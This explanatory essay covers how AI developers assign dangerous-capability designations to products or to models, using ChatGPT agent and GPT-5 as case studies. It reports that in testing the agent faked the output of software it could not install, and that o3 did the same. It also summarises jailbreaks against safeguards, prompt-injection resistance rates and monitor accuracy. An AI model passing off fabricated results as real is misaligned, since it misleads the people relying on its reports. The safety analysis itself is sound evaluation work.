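# Risk designations and safeguards assigned per AI product rather than per model

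## Models, settings, products and if-then commitments

A risk designation is an AI developer's decision to treat one of its systems as having reached a stated level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. These decisions matter because several large developers have promised that when a system reaches such a level, they will add safeguards against misuse or theft and hold the system back until those safeguards are ready. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published such promises in 2023 and 2024.

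The developers wrote those promises mostly about models, but they release products to the public, and these can share a model or use several. In 2025 some developers began to apply a risk designation to a single product, or to a single reasoning version of a system, but not to closely related versions. An early case was ChatGPT agent, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that operates a web browser and runs code.

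### One model, offered four ways

Suppose a developer trains a large language model named Heron. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network gives good answers. After that, the weights don't change. From here on, *model* means one trained network with one set of weights.

As a chat assistant, Heron answers in a second or two. Subscribers can also switch on long reasoning, which has Heron work on a problem for several minutes, writing out intermediate steps and dropping false starts before it replies. A separate agent product gives Heron a web browser and a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer), so it can look up papers, run code, fill in an order form and retry when something fails. Programmers can also reach Heron through an API, an interface that lets their software send it requests. They write their own instructions and connect whatever tools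 they like.

All four use the same weights. Quick chat and long reasoning differ only in a *setting*, a way of running the model that changes its answers but not its weights. A *product* is everything a user encounters: the model or models, their settings, the tools, the safeguards and the terms of access. OpenAI's "dots" are a real example of a product. OpenAI (2026) describes them as always-on agents that it built on existing model and agent capabilities and that run on its model GPT-6 Astra.

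Suppose testers find that Heron can coach a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure when it has long reasoning and a browser, but not in quick chat. The developer could designate the weights, which would require safeguards on every offering, including quick chat. It could designate the long-reasoning setting, wherever users can switch it on. Or it could designate only the agent, if it thinks the danger comes from combining long reasoning with a browser. All three choices are coherent, but they leave out different things. Designating only the agent looks hardest to defend for the API, because a customer can supply a browser and a terminal and get something close to the agent.

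Heron is simpler than most real cases. A developer may train a model further before turning it into an agent, which changes the weights, so the agent runs on a different model whatever it is called. When commentators write that a company treats "the same model" as dangerous in one product and harmless in another, the two products may therefore be running on different models. One model may then be more capable than the other, whereas if the model is the same, the difference in treatment has to come from settings, tools or access.

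### If-then commitments

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. A week after the first policy came out, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and was then called ARC Evals, set out the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Such a policy states what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point continuing would be too dangerous until the protections improve. METR also wanted each policy to describe how the developer would test for early warning signs, whether it was prepared to pause, and how outsiders could check that it kept its word.

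In a footnote to that document, METR interprets "scaling" broadly to include better plugins and tools, better prompting and new fine-tuning methods as well as larger models. On that reading, a developer could cross a limit by giving an old model new tools.

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, gave a fuller account in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In the general form, if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development if it needs more time to implement them. Karnofsky's extended example has the four parts that recur in every later case: a threat, a threshold, a test and a set of safeguards.

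The threat is that a model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and even fewer also want to make one. A model that could give anyone expert advice would remove the protection this rarity provides.

Karnofsky calls the threshold a "tripwire". A model reaches it when its interactive advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The paper's notes give rough figures, such as a chance above 10 percent for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep knowledge of the field.

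Once a model crosses the tripwire, the developer may offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting the dangerous advice out of it, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it. Training the model to refuse is not enough to meet the first requirement, because users find "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get around the refusals. Refusals also offer no protection if the weights leak, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

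A developer that designates risk by product can put a stricter filter on its agent than on its chat assistant. But if both products use the same model weights, it cannot secure the weights more tightly for one than for the other.

Part of the appeal of if-then commitments was political. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon could expect real protections soon, while people who doubt the danger will ever arrive would be agreeing to little more than some testing. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, however, Karnofsky called the work "experimenting and prototyping", thought voluntary promises alone were unlikely to keep risks low, and wanted regulation to follow. METR wrote much the same.

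The companies describe their capability thresholds differently. Google DeepMind calls them critical capability levels, Anthropic ties them to numbered safety standards, and OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. Most of the disputed designations concern OpenAI's High level.

### What OpenAI means by High

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The 2025 version covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A system has High capability if it could significantly increase the risk from an existing route to such harm, and Critical capability if it could open a new route with no ready precedent.

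For biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so the term excludes people with no training. The word "known" excludes new pathogens; a model that enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new pathogen is Critical. OpenAI measures the help against what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. That baseline predates today's chatbots, so a model can count as High even if last year's model already gave equally good help.

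In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called this "novice uplift" and said the company expected some successors of its reasoning model o3 to reach the level. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reports that he distinguished it from creating entirely unknown biological threats, which he did not think models had made possible yet.

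If OpenAI designates a system High in biology, it must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of misuse before it releases the system outside the company. It can make that case by showing that users cannot get dangerous help from the system, by showing that monitors would catch and stop them before they did unacceptable damage, or by restricting access to people it has grounds to trust. It must also apply security controls, such as layered defenses, tight limits on which employees can reach the weights, and independent audits. OpenAI expects these controls to be in place during development, earlier than the safeguards against misuse.

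OpenAI staff run the tests and compile a Capabilities Report. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads it and judges whether the system has crossed the threshold, since no test score triggers a designation or safeguards automatically. OpenAI describes this judgment as holistic. It includes how far the tests themselves can be trusted, and the group can make it on incomplete evidence. If the system has crossed the threshold, the group also reviews a second report on the safeguards and recommends whether to deploy. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

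### Designating before there is proof

Karnofsky's paper explains why the evidence is nearly always incomplete. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would recruit determined people with no relevant expertise, give some of them the model and the rest only ordinary sources, and count how many in each group made and released a weapon. Researchers can instead ask novices to do comparable laboratory work with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but such studies are expensive and slow. They can also have a human expert advise novices over chat, as a future model might, and turn the transcripts into automated test questions. Most testing in 2024 was simpler still, consisting of biology and chemistry questions that are strictly easier than the real task.

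Failing an easy test is much stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability than passing is that it has one. A model that could coach a novice through making a weapon could surely answer questions about the steps involved, so a model that answers them badly very probably cannot coach. A model that answers them well may still be unable to coach, because it may have memorized similar questions, and because answering them is easier than guiding a real beginner through months of failed attempts.

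While models kept failing tests for dangerous capabilities, a developer could cite the failures as evidence that they were safe. Once a model passes, the developer loses that argument, but the pass doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. The developer can commission harder tests, but release schedules may not leave time for them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its testing therefore has to rely on automated evaluations that can keep up, alongside slower expert studies.

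Even when a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, it may still have that capability, because the testers may not have drawn out the most the model can do, an effort the field calls elicitation. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. OpenAI tries to avoid the problem by testing with the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. It still regards the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Karnofsky makes the point most relevant to products, which is that a model that looks harmless in testing might show the dangerous capability with different prompts, different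 fine-tuning or more tools. A reassuring result for Heron in quick chat is therefore weak evidence that Heron is safe with a browser.

Karnofsky's remedy is a buffer, so that the "then" part of the commitment takes effect when tests suggest that the tripwire is fairly near, without waiting for signs that the model has reached it. Anthropic has a similar rule, described in its *Activating ASL-3 Protections*. The company must apply stronger protections if a model reaches a threshold, or if it has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under those stronger protections while stating that it did not know whether the model needed them. This gave Anthropic practice running the protections, and it kept the right to relax them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

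This is a precautionary designation, in which the developer acts as though the system has reached the threshold because it cannot rule that out. Some of these designations are later confirmed. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model still in development, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold, after more tests, including some in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into working attacks. Between the two announcements, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company had begun rewriting the framework because its models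 were approaching or reaching the Critical levels.

Other designations may stay in doubt as long as the system is on the market. It also seems to be getting harder to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidence in this was becoming difficult to reach and rested on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

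METR worried in 2023 about evaluations that constantly raise false alarms, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. These drawbacks give a developer that only suspects a risk some reason to limit the designation to the product that prompted it. ChatGPT agent fits that pattern. *Risky Business*, an explainer from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes OpenAI's reasoning as based on a risk that the agent could meaningfully help novices create biological agents capable of severe harm.

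But it is hard to justify designating only one product on the ground that "we cannot rule it out." If a developer had shown that Heron's agent was dangerous and its chat assistant was not, that finding would justify treating them differently. If the developer only has doubts about the agent, someone still has to decide, and on what evidence, whether those doubts extend to close relatives such as the long-reasoning setting, the API, or a sibling model with slightly different weights.

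## ChatGPT agent, July 2025

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a mode of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a virtual computer. A subscriber could ask it to compare three competitors and make slides about them, or to plan a Japanese breakfast and buy the ingredients. OpenAI announced the same day that it would treat the release as having High capability in biology and chemistry. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* that no earlier OpenAI product had received that classification.

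### A new model in the o3 family

ChatGPT agent combined two existing OpenAI products. Deep research, released in February 2025, read large numbers of web pages and wrote reports, but it couldn't operate interactive sites or open pages that required a login. Operator could scroll, click and type in a browser, but it was weak at long analysis. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), many requests to Operator were better suited to deep research. OpenAI merged the two teams and equipped the agent with a terminal that had limited network access, and with "connectors" that let it read a user's accounts, such as Gmail and Google Drive.

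OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls the agent "a new agentic model in the same family as OpenAI o3". OpenAI trained this model to ask before completing a purchase, to ignore malicious instructions on web pages, and to refuse certain requests about biology, and this further training changed its weights. The card also reports the model's test results separately from those of o3 with browsing and of Operator's o3-based version. So when OpenAI treated the agent as High and o3 as not High, it was classifying two different models, rather than one model with different tools.

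It is harder to tell how much the two models differed. The card doesn't state whether OpenAI built the agent's model from o3 or, if it did, how. Tools alone don't distinguish them either, because o3 and the smaller o4-mini could already browse the web, run Python code and search files when OpenAI released them in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*.

OpenAI was also inconsistent about what it had designated as High. In the card, it refers to treating "this launch" as High in one place and "this release" in another. In the announcement, it applies the designation to the product, ChatGPT agent. Yet a table of safety scores in the card labels o4-mini "not a High capability model in biology", as if High were a property of models.

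In July 2025, ChatGPT agent had only one model, so a designation for the product had the same effect as one for the model. This was no longer true once the product had other models. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists GPT-5.1, two versions of GPT-5 and the much older GPT-4o among the models that users could run in it. A designation for the product would have carried over to any model OpenAI put in it, while a designation for the July model would have required OpenAI to make a separate decision about each replacement.

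### Small steps that add up

OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was taking a precautionary approach. Fortune's headline went further and presented the danger as established.

OpenAI's reason was that it believed several recent improvements could together push a model past the High threshold, even if each might look minor alone. It had already described earlier models as "on the cusp" of High, first deep research in February and then o3 and o4-mini in April, and the agent was a little better than they were.

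This addresses a weakness in testing one release at a time. If a developer only checks whether each new model is much more dangerous than the last, every model can pass and the developer can still end up with a very dangerous one. At some point it has to stop and say that the total increase in danger is too large.

But the argument makes the cutoff partly arbitrary. OpenAI has no test score at which High begins, and it describes o3 as just below the High threshold and the agent as slightly more capable. Someone who cannot rule out that the agent has reached the threshold should be almost as unsure about o3.

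Two OpenAI employees publicly defended the decision. Boaz Barak, a member of the technical staff, argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so safety depends more on how few people have the knowledge and laboratory skill. According to Nolan, Barak thought that without safeguards the agent could make up for some of that missing expertise by giving advice closer to a specialist's, and that releasing it without strong protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". Keren Gu, a safety researcher, repeated that the company had no definitive evidence and had activated the safeguards anyway.

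### What the biology tests found

OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of the agent, one trained not to refuse, for most of its biology tests. Because the agent had web access, it could find an answer key online and score highly without having the ability the test was meant to measure. OpenAI marked the tests where it knew or suspected that this had happened.

| Test | Human baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
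| 350 unpublished questions on troubleshooting virology experiments | 40% on average | Agent no better than earlier models; all of them, even GPT-4o, above the baseline |
| 108 open-ended questions on errors in laboratory protocols | 42% for the median and 54% for the consensus of 19 PhD scientists | Agent scored highest, but below both baselines |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge that outsiders rarely have | 63% for a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the expert consensus | All models above 63%, none above 80% |
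| Long-form questions on five stages of creating a biological threat | None given | Agent and o3 with browsing both above 20% at every stage |

None of these results shows a jump. The protocol test comes closest, but changes in scoring affected its results about as much as changes in the models did. In April, OpenAI reported that a helpful-only o3 with browsing scored 43 percent, just above the median scientist. By July, it had removed more contaminated results and o3's score had dropped. That month, OpenAI reported that the agent, though more capable than o3, scored below the median scientist.

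The best evidence of a real gain came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. Eight members of its AI group used a helpful-only agent through the ordinary ChatGPT interface. They found it better than o3 on tasks that depend on finding and comparing many sources, and roughly equal on other tasks. They thought its ability to work with many sources gave it some qualitatively new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious person.

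SecureBio gave the agent only 15 virology questions that o3 usually got wrong, and the agent got them wrong too. On two further sets, covering work with human pathogens and general molecular biology, the agent scored below o3. The lower scores may have been an accident, because the product seemed to change during testing. It began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, whereas it had previously worked through a long series of searches.

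SecureBio then picked ten questions from its World-Class Biology benchmark that require a thorough literature search, such as questions whose answer appears in only one publication. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. The difference is large, but the sample is very small. If o3 had a 15 percent chance on each question, it would get four or more right by luck in about one run out of 20. SecureBio had also chosen questions that o3 typically missed, which favors any other model compared with it. The result is consistent with what the testers observed elsewhere, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

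The testers also gave the agent tasks that required it to act. It almost always got a perfect score on a programming task in DNA design. It partly completed a simulated task in acquiring a pathogen, getting past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. On a third task, it couldn't install the specialist software it needed, so it wrote substitute scripts and passed off their output as the software's, a failure the testers had also seen in o3. Two virologists then questioned the agent for about ten hours and found that it cited obscure publications more accurately than earlier models and could handle several connected requests at once.

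OpenAI separately invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to use a helpful-only agent for three to five hours each. Their average rating of its success on the tasks they tried was about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. They rated it close to a subject-matter expert at answering questions. It did worse at carrying out actions, perhaps because of incomplete responses and technical glitches.

The seven experts expected the agent to help graduate students most, along with researchers from neighboring fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skill and judgment. The agent also made mistakes that could cause even a semi-experienced person to lose months of work and thousands of dollars. The experts worried most about a resourceful novice who kept going regardless. The ratings are therefore least alarming for novices, the group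 OpenAI's threshold concerns. They don't rule out the danger, and OpenAI didn't need them to establish it under a precautionary standard.

Experts from Signature Science, a national security and life sciences firm, tested whether the agent could help design new biological threats. They rated none of its attempts as Critical. The agent could summarize the published literature well, but they saw no significant help beyond existing resources.

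Overall, the biology evidence points more to better research than to better action. That matters for the decision to designate only the agent, because OpenAI's earlier deep research product could already do research. SecureBio compared the agent with o3, so its results don't establish how much better the agent was than deep research at biology. Outside biology, the agent scored 68.9 percent on BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of finding obscure facts online, which OpenAI gives as 17.4 points above deep research.

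The agent's results on other dangerous-capability tests explain why the designation covered only biology and chemistry. Although the agent was trained to use a browser and a terminal, OpenAI found almost no difference between it and earlier models in hacking and programming. OpenAI gave each model 12 attempts at each of more than 100 hacking puzzles. The agent did slightly better than o3 and o4-mini on college-level puzzles and slightly worse on high-school and professional ones. None of the three could break through either of two simulated networks unless OpenAI supplied part of the solution. The agent also did no better than o3 at software engineering or reproducing AI research.

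### A trial with novices

OpenAI also tested people, first trying the method on experienced testers without a background in biosafety. It then had a contractor recruit people trained in science or engineering fields other than biology. All of them spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent, then took two one-hour quizzes with 10 to 15 long-answer questions about producing either abrin (a plant toxin) or anthrax. They took one quiz with search engines and other ordinary resources but no language model, and the other with ChatGPT agent as well.

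| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

The ± figures are 95 percent confidence intervals. With the agent, the average score was 5.8 points higher on the abrin quiz and 0.9 points lower on the anthrax quiz.

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, defined as a Cohen's *d* of 0.6. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. In this study, 0.6 is roughly 13 to 16 percentage points. OpenAI tested whether the agent's effect was larger than that. The p-values were 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax, so the data did not support an effect of that size.

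A large effect on these quizzes looks unlikely, more clearly for anthrax than for abrin. The p-values are so close to 1 that they are evidence against a large effect, rather than just a failure to show one. Reversing the test, to check whether the effect was smaller than 0.6, would give p-values of about 0.05 for abrin and 0.01 for anthrax.

A moderate effect is still quite possible. If the groups are treated as separate samples, the published figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15 on the abrin quiz, and from a loss of 13 to a gain of 11 on the anthrax quiz. The abrin scores were also about twice as spread out with the agent as without it. Perhaps the agent helped some people a lot but refused or misled others. An average would hide that difference, even though the few who do well matter most for this kind of threat.

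The participants used a pre-release version of the product with its safeguards in place, so the trial is evidence only about whether the safeguarded agent would help a novice during an hour of use. The High threshold concerns what the same model would do for a novice without those safeguards. The trial can't show that, so its weak result does not count against the designation.

The trial doesn't count for much in favor of the safeguards either. OpenAI's own analysis was that a real attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. Yet OpenAI cites the trial as evidence of a low risk that users could piece together dangerous information over many sessions. Two one-hour quizzes hardly test that, and they don't test laboratory work, where the seven experts thought beginners would struggle most. OpenAI concedes that the exercise was an imperfect proxy for real conditions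 and claims only "some additional reassurance" from it.

### Safeguards that came with the designation

In April, OpenAI had argued that o3 was safe to release because it wasn't capable enough to be designated High. It couldn't make that argument for the agent, so it argued instead that the safeguards would work even if the model was dangerous. Any failure in the safeguards therefore mattered more than before.

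OpenAI planned for misuse by novices, the case that defines the High designation, and by experts getting help with a known threat, which its outside advisers had raised. It sorted biological content into assistance with weapons, detailed dual-use help (which could serve either medicine or a weapon), and general scientific explanation.

As the first layer of safeguards, OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and never to give detailed, practical assistance on dual-use topics. On difficult prompts written by biologists who were trying to get unsafe answers, the agent responded safely 87.9 percent of the time, compared with 77.9 percent for o4-mini. On a filtered set of risky prompts resembling real traffic, the agent responded safely 96.9 percent of the time and o4-mini 90.5 percent.

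Two automated monitors checked every conversation with the agent, including users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers. A fast classifier passed anything related to biology to a slower reasoning model, which decided whether the user could see the response.

For each monitor, OpenAI reports recall, the share of relevant content the monitor catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. The fast classifier had a recall of 96.0 percent and a precision of 73.7 percent in detecting biology content. The reasoning monitor, tested on deliberately hard cases, had a recall of 83.8 percent and a precision of 64.7 percent, so it missed about one dangerous response in six and about a third of its alarms were false. OpenAI had chosen to catch more dangerous content even though this meant blocking some harmless work.

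These figures come from a different test than the one used for the monitor that OpenAI put on o3 and o4-mini in April. The April monitor caught all but 4 of 309 unsafe conversations, a recall of 98.7 percent. The July test set included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so the lower figures don't mean that the monitor had become worse.

OpenAI also scanned conversations for signs that someone was trying to build a biological weapon. Human specialists reviewed suspicious accounts and could ban them or, in extreme cases, notify the police. OpenAI tested this process on two days of its own testers' conversations, and its staff flagged and banned every tester who had been active. The result is encouraging for catching people who press hard for dangerous answers, but less informative about someone who asks carefully or returns under another name. OpenAI says it has measures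 against repeat offenders but gives no results for those measures.

Outside testers, including biologists, the research group FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, found ways around early versions of the safeguards, and OpenAI reports fixing the serious ones. It expected that more might turn up after release, so it set up a team to fix them quickly and a bug bounty for selected researchers to report flaws in the biological protections. OpenAI accepted that someone could still find an unknown method that worked in general. It thought the risk was small enough because such methods are hard to find, people who look for them may lose their accounts, and it expected to hear about any that became public. The last reason does not apply to an attacker who keeps a method secret.

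OpenAI was building a "trusted access" program for legitimate researchers. It would give vetted customers in fields such as biodefense detailed answers on dual-use topics while still blocking help with weapons. The program wasn't ready at launch, so at first those researchers faced the same restrictions as everyone else.

The remaining safeguard was security for the weights. The helpful-only version would be especially useful to a thief because it had no refusals to remove. OpenAI lists access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on data leaving its systems, monitoring, and teams that look for insider threats. But it describes these measures only briefly, and it doesn't state that they meet the security standard its framework requires for High or mention an independent audit. OpenAI may well have met the standard, but an outside reader can't tell from the card, though it does include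 figures for assessing the monitors.

### Safeguards that did not depend on it

OpenAI covers several of the agent's more visible protections separately, as mitigations for this product. They were unrelated to biology, and most would have made sense regardless of the model's knowledge of pathogens.

OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent addressed two dangers to the user. One is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to get the agent to, for example, send private data to a stranger. The other is an ordinary mistake, such as buying the wrong thing. OpenAI had the agent ask for confirmation before purchases and other consequential actions. In a "watch mode", the agent paused if the user looked away while it was working somewhere sensitive, such as an email account. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent, so that an attacker could not extract what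 it held, and restricted what the agent's terminal could fetch from the internet.

In tests, the agent asked for confirmation 91 percent of the time when it should have, and every time before a financial transaction. It ignored irrelevant instructions in its visual browser in 95 percent of cases, compared with 89 percent for the o3-based Operator. It resisted 67 percent of attacks that tried to get it to fetch and leak sensitive information, while Operator resisted 75 percent. These scores measure the model's behavior without the filters around it.

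Operator already had confirmations and watch mode, so their presence in the agent doesn't show that OpenAI thought the agent was biologically dangerous. These features protect users from strangers and accidents. The biological safeguards protect the public from malicious users, who could simply approve a confirmation request.

### What the related products had

| Product or model | Weights | OpenAI's biological rating |
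|---|---|---|
| Deep research, February 2025 | An early o3, tuned for browsing | Medium, under the older framework |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Two separate models | Below High |
| Operator | Versions based on GPT-4o and o3 | Not High |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | A new model in the o3 family | High, as a precaution |

OpenAI released deep research on February 2, 2025, without a system card. *We're in Deep Research*, a commentary on the launch, criticized the lack of one and published a statement from OpenAI that it had rated the early o3 behind the product as Medium risk. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) followed on February 25, before the company extended the product beyond its most expensive subscription. The card said that deep research could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat, which was enough for a Medium rating. A different group of experts,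 after limited use, told OpenAI that the product would not fully enable an average novice.

OpenAI made that assessment under the framework it replaced in April. The old rules allowed release only if a model scored Medium or lower after safeguards, so a High score after safeguards would have blocked deep research's release. The new rules had no such restriction, which made it much easier for OpenAI to declare a High rating. There is no direct evidence that this influenced the July decision.

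Deep research still had some safeguards against biological threats. OpenAI filtered dangerous material out of the training data, taught the model to apply its safety policies, and monitored use for chemical and biological threats. For o3 and o4-mini, it added a monitor that could block responses. But because none of these systems had reached High, OpenAI didn't have to produce a safeguards report like the one it later produced for the agent, or show that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. OpenAI said it had taken these measures anyway.

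The agent's safeguards differed from o3's in degree. Both had training and a monitor aimed at biological misuse, but the agent had stricter training, a two-stage check on all its traffic, and a formal finding that its safeguards as a whole were sufficient. OpenAI could probably have given o3 the same protection, since the UK institute began its testing on o3 with an earlier version of the agent's safeguards.

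After July, users could still choose related products with lighter safeguards. OpenAI planned to close Operator within weeks but kept the original deep research in the same menu as the agent. In a July update to *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI told users that agent mode could search "even deeper and broader" and that the older version remained available. Anyone who found the agent too cautious about biology could switch to this less capable and less protected tool without leaving the page.

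OpenAI introduced the agent only on ChatGPT subscription plans, and customers could not give it their own standing instructions. Through the API, however, software developers could use o3 and o4-mini, write such instructions and connect tools. OpenAI's card for those models doesn't specify whether the biological monitor covered API traffic. The company also made the deep research versions of both models available through the API, with web search and code execution, as The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* reports. A developer could therefore build something resembling the agent from models that OpenAI had not classed as High. It would have lacked the agent's own training, and SecureBio's results suggest that it would have been somewhat worse at searching the literature.

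Deep research was at first available only in ChatGPT. In its system card, OpenAI rated the persuasion risk as Medium and said it was rethinking how to assess that risk. The persuasion section doesn't mention the API, so it doesn't show that OpenAI withheld deep research from developers for fear of automated propaganda. OpenAI argued there that deep research was a poor tool for mass persuasion because it was slow, used a lot of computing power and had low usage limits. Two of those three points depend at least partly on how OpenAI ran and sold the system. OpenAI was therefore already considering the risk of a product, and not only of a model, five months before the agent.

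### Praise, and the question about o3

Biosecurity specialists welcomed the decision. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran of the Nuclear Threat Initiative presented it as a model for other developers because OpenAI had acted without waiting for definitive evidence, published a detailed system card, and brought in outside testers. Teran still wanted to know how well the protections would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for trusted access, and how quickly it could catch someone trying to misuse the system.

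OpenAI seems to deserve the praise for acting early. Proof would have required something like Karnofsky's ideal experiment, which nobody can run. The expert ratings and SecureBio's observations gave OpenAI reasonable grounds for concern. If it was wrong about the risk, the harm was some blocked biology questions and some annoyed researchers.

OpenAI's decision to treat the agent differently from o3 is harder to defend. OpenAI's best argument is that the agent's literature searches and handling of multi-part requests were a real addition, and that a company has to start somewhere. A new release is also the easiest place to start, since nobody has yet built anything on it that stricter filters would break. But the agent showed little or no gain on most of the standard biology tests, and OpenAI's explanation relied on its earlier models already being close to the threshold. The facts that justify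 caution about the agent also justify a good deal of caution about o3. The card gives no reason to think o3 was safely below the threshold, only the April finding that it hadn't crossed it.

In its *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI also treated its next major reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High, "similarly to ChatGPT agent", even though that model was mainly for ordinary chat and API use. This makes it more likely that the July designation reflected the rising ability of OpenAI's models in general, and that the agent was the first release after the company had become worried.

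## GPT-5's reasoning and fast models, August 2025 to May 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, three weeks after ChatGPT agent. ChatGPT users saw one new name, but it covered several models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a fast model called gpt-5-main answers most questions, and a slower one, gpt-5-thinking, reasons through harder ones. Each has a smaller "mini" version for people who have reached their usage limit. Software called a router picks the model that answers each message.

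OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High capability in biology and chemistry, again as a precaution. It announced no such decision about gpt-5-main. OpenAI first treated one of its fast models as High almost nine months later, even though ChatGPT used these models most.

### Separate models behind one name

The fast and reasoning models have different weights. OpenAI presents gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. It lists only the thinking models among those it trained to reason, and it planned to combine the two kinds of ability in a single model later. It doesn't state whether both grew out of the same earlier network. The difference in treatment was therefore a difference between two models. (The Pro option, gpt-5-thinking-pro, is only a setting of gpt-5-thinking, and OpenAI treated it as High too.)

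*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the series, argues that OpenAI deliberately blurred the meaning of "model" by presenting routing, safety training and reasoning options as parts of GPT-5. This is a fair criticism of the product name. In the system card, OpenAI distinguishes the models clearly enough but doesn't discuss each model's dangerous capabilities separately.

| Model | Predecessor | Named as High in biology | Biology monitors and account checks |
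|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | No | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano (API only) | GPT-4.1-nano | No | Not stated |
| gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | No | Not stated |
| gpt-5-main-mini | GPT-4o-mini | No | Not stated |

OpenAI wrote that the whole GPT-5 series fell short of High for cybersecurity, but it made no comparable statement for biology and did not say whether gpt-5-main reached that threshold. It named only gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini when describing the safeguards, although it also referred to treating "this launch" as High, which could include every model. In 2026, OpenAI confirmed the narrower reading by calling a much later release its first fast model to be treated as High.

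Even where its safeguards are "not stated", gpt-5-main had some protection, because OpenAI trained all the GPT-5 models with what it calls safe completions. Older models learned either to answer a request or to refuse it, while this training rewards the most helpful answer that stays within policy, such as a general explanation of a dual-use topic without the laboratory details. OpenAI may also have run its biology monitors on gpt-5-main without saying so.

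### A precaution without a jump in ability

The biology results for gpt-5-thinking look much like those for o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in April. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that had tested ChatGPT agent, ran both models ten times on each of its question sets. It also had experts answer questions matched to their specialties.

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
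|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | None given |

Versions of the two models without refusals were about as close. The new model did slightly better at a DNA design task that included evading the screening of DNA orders (57.9 percent against 49.3), worse at programming a laboratory robot, and almost the same at designing plasmids, which are small rings of DNA. SecureBio's testers also questioned both manually and judged them broadly similar.

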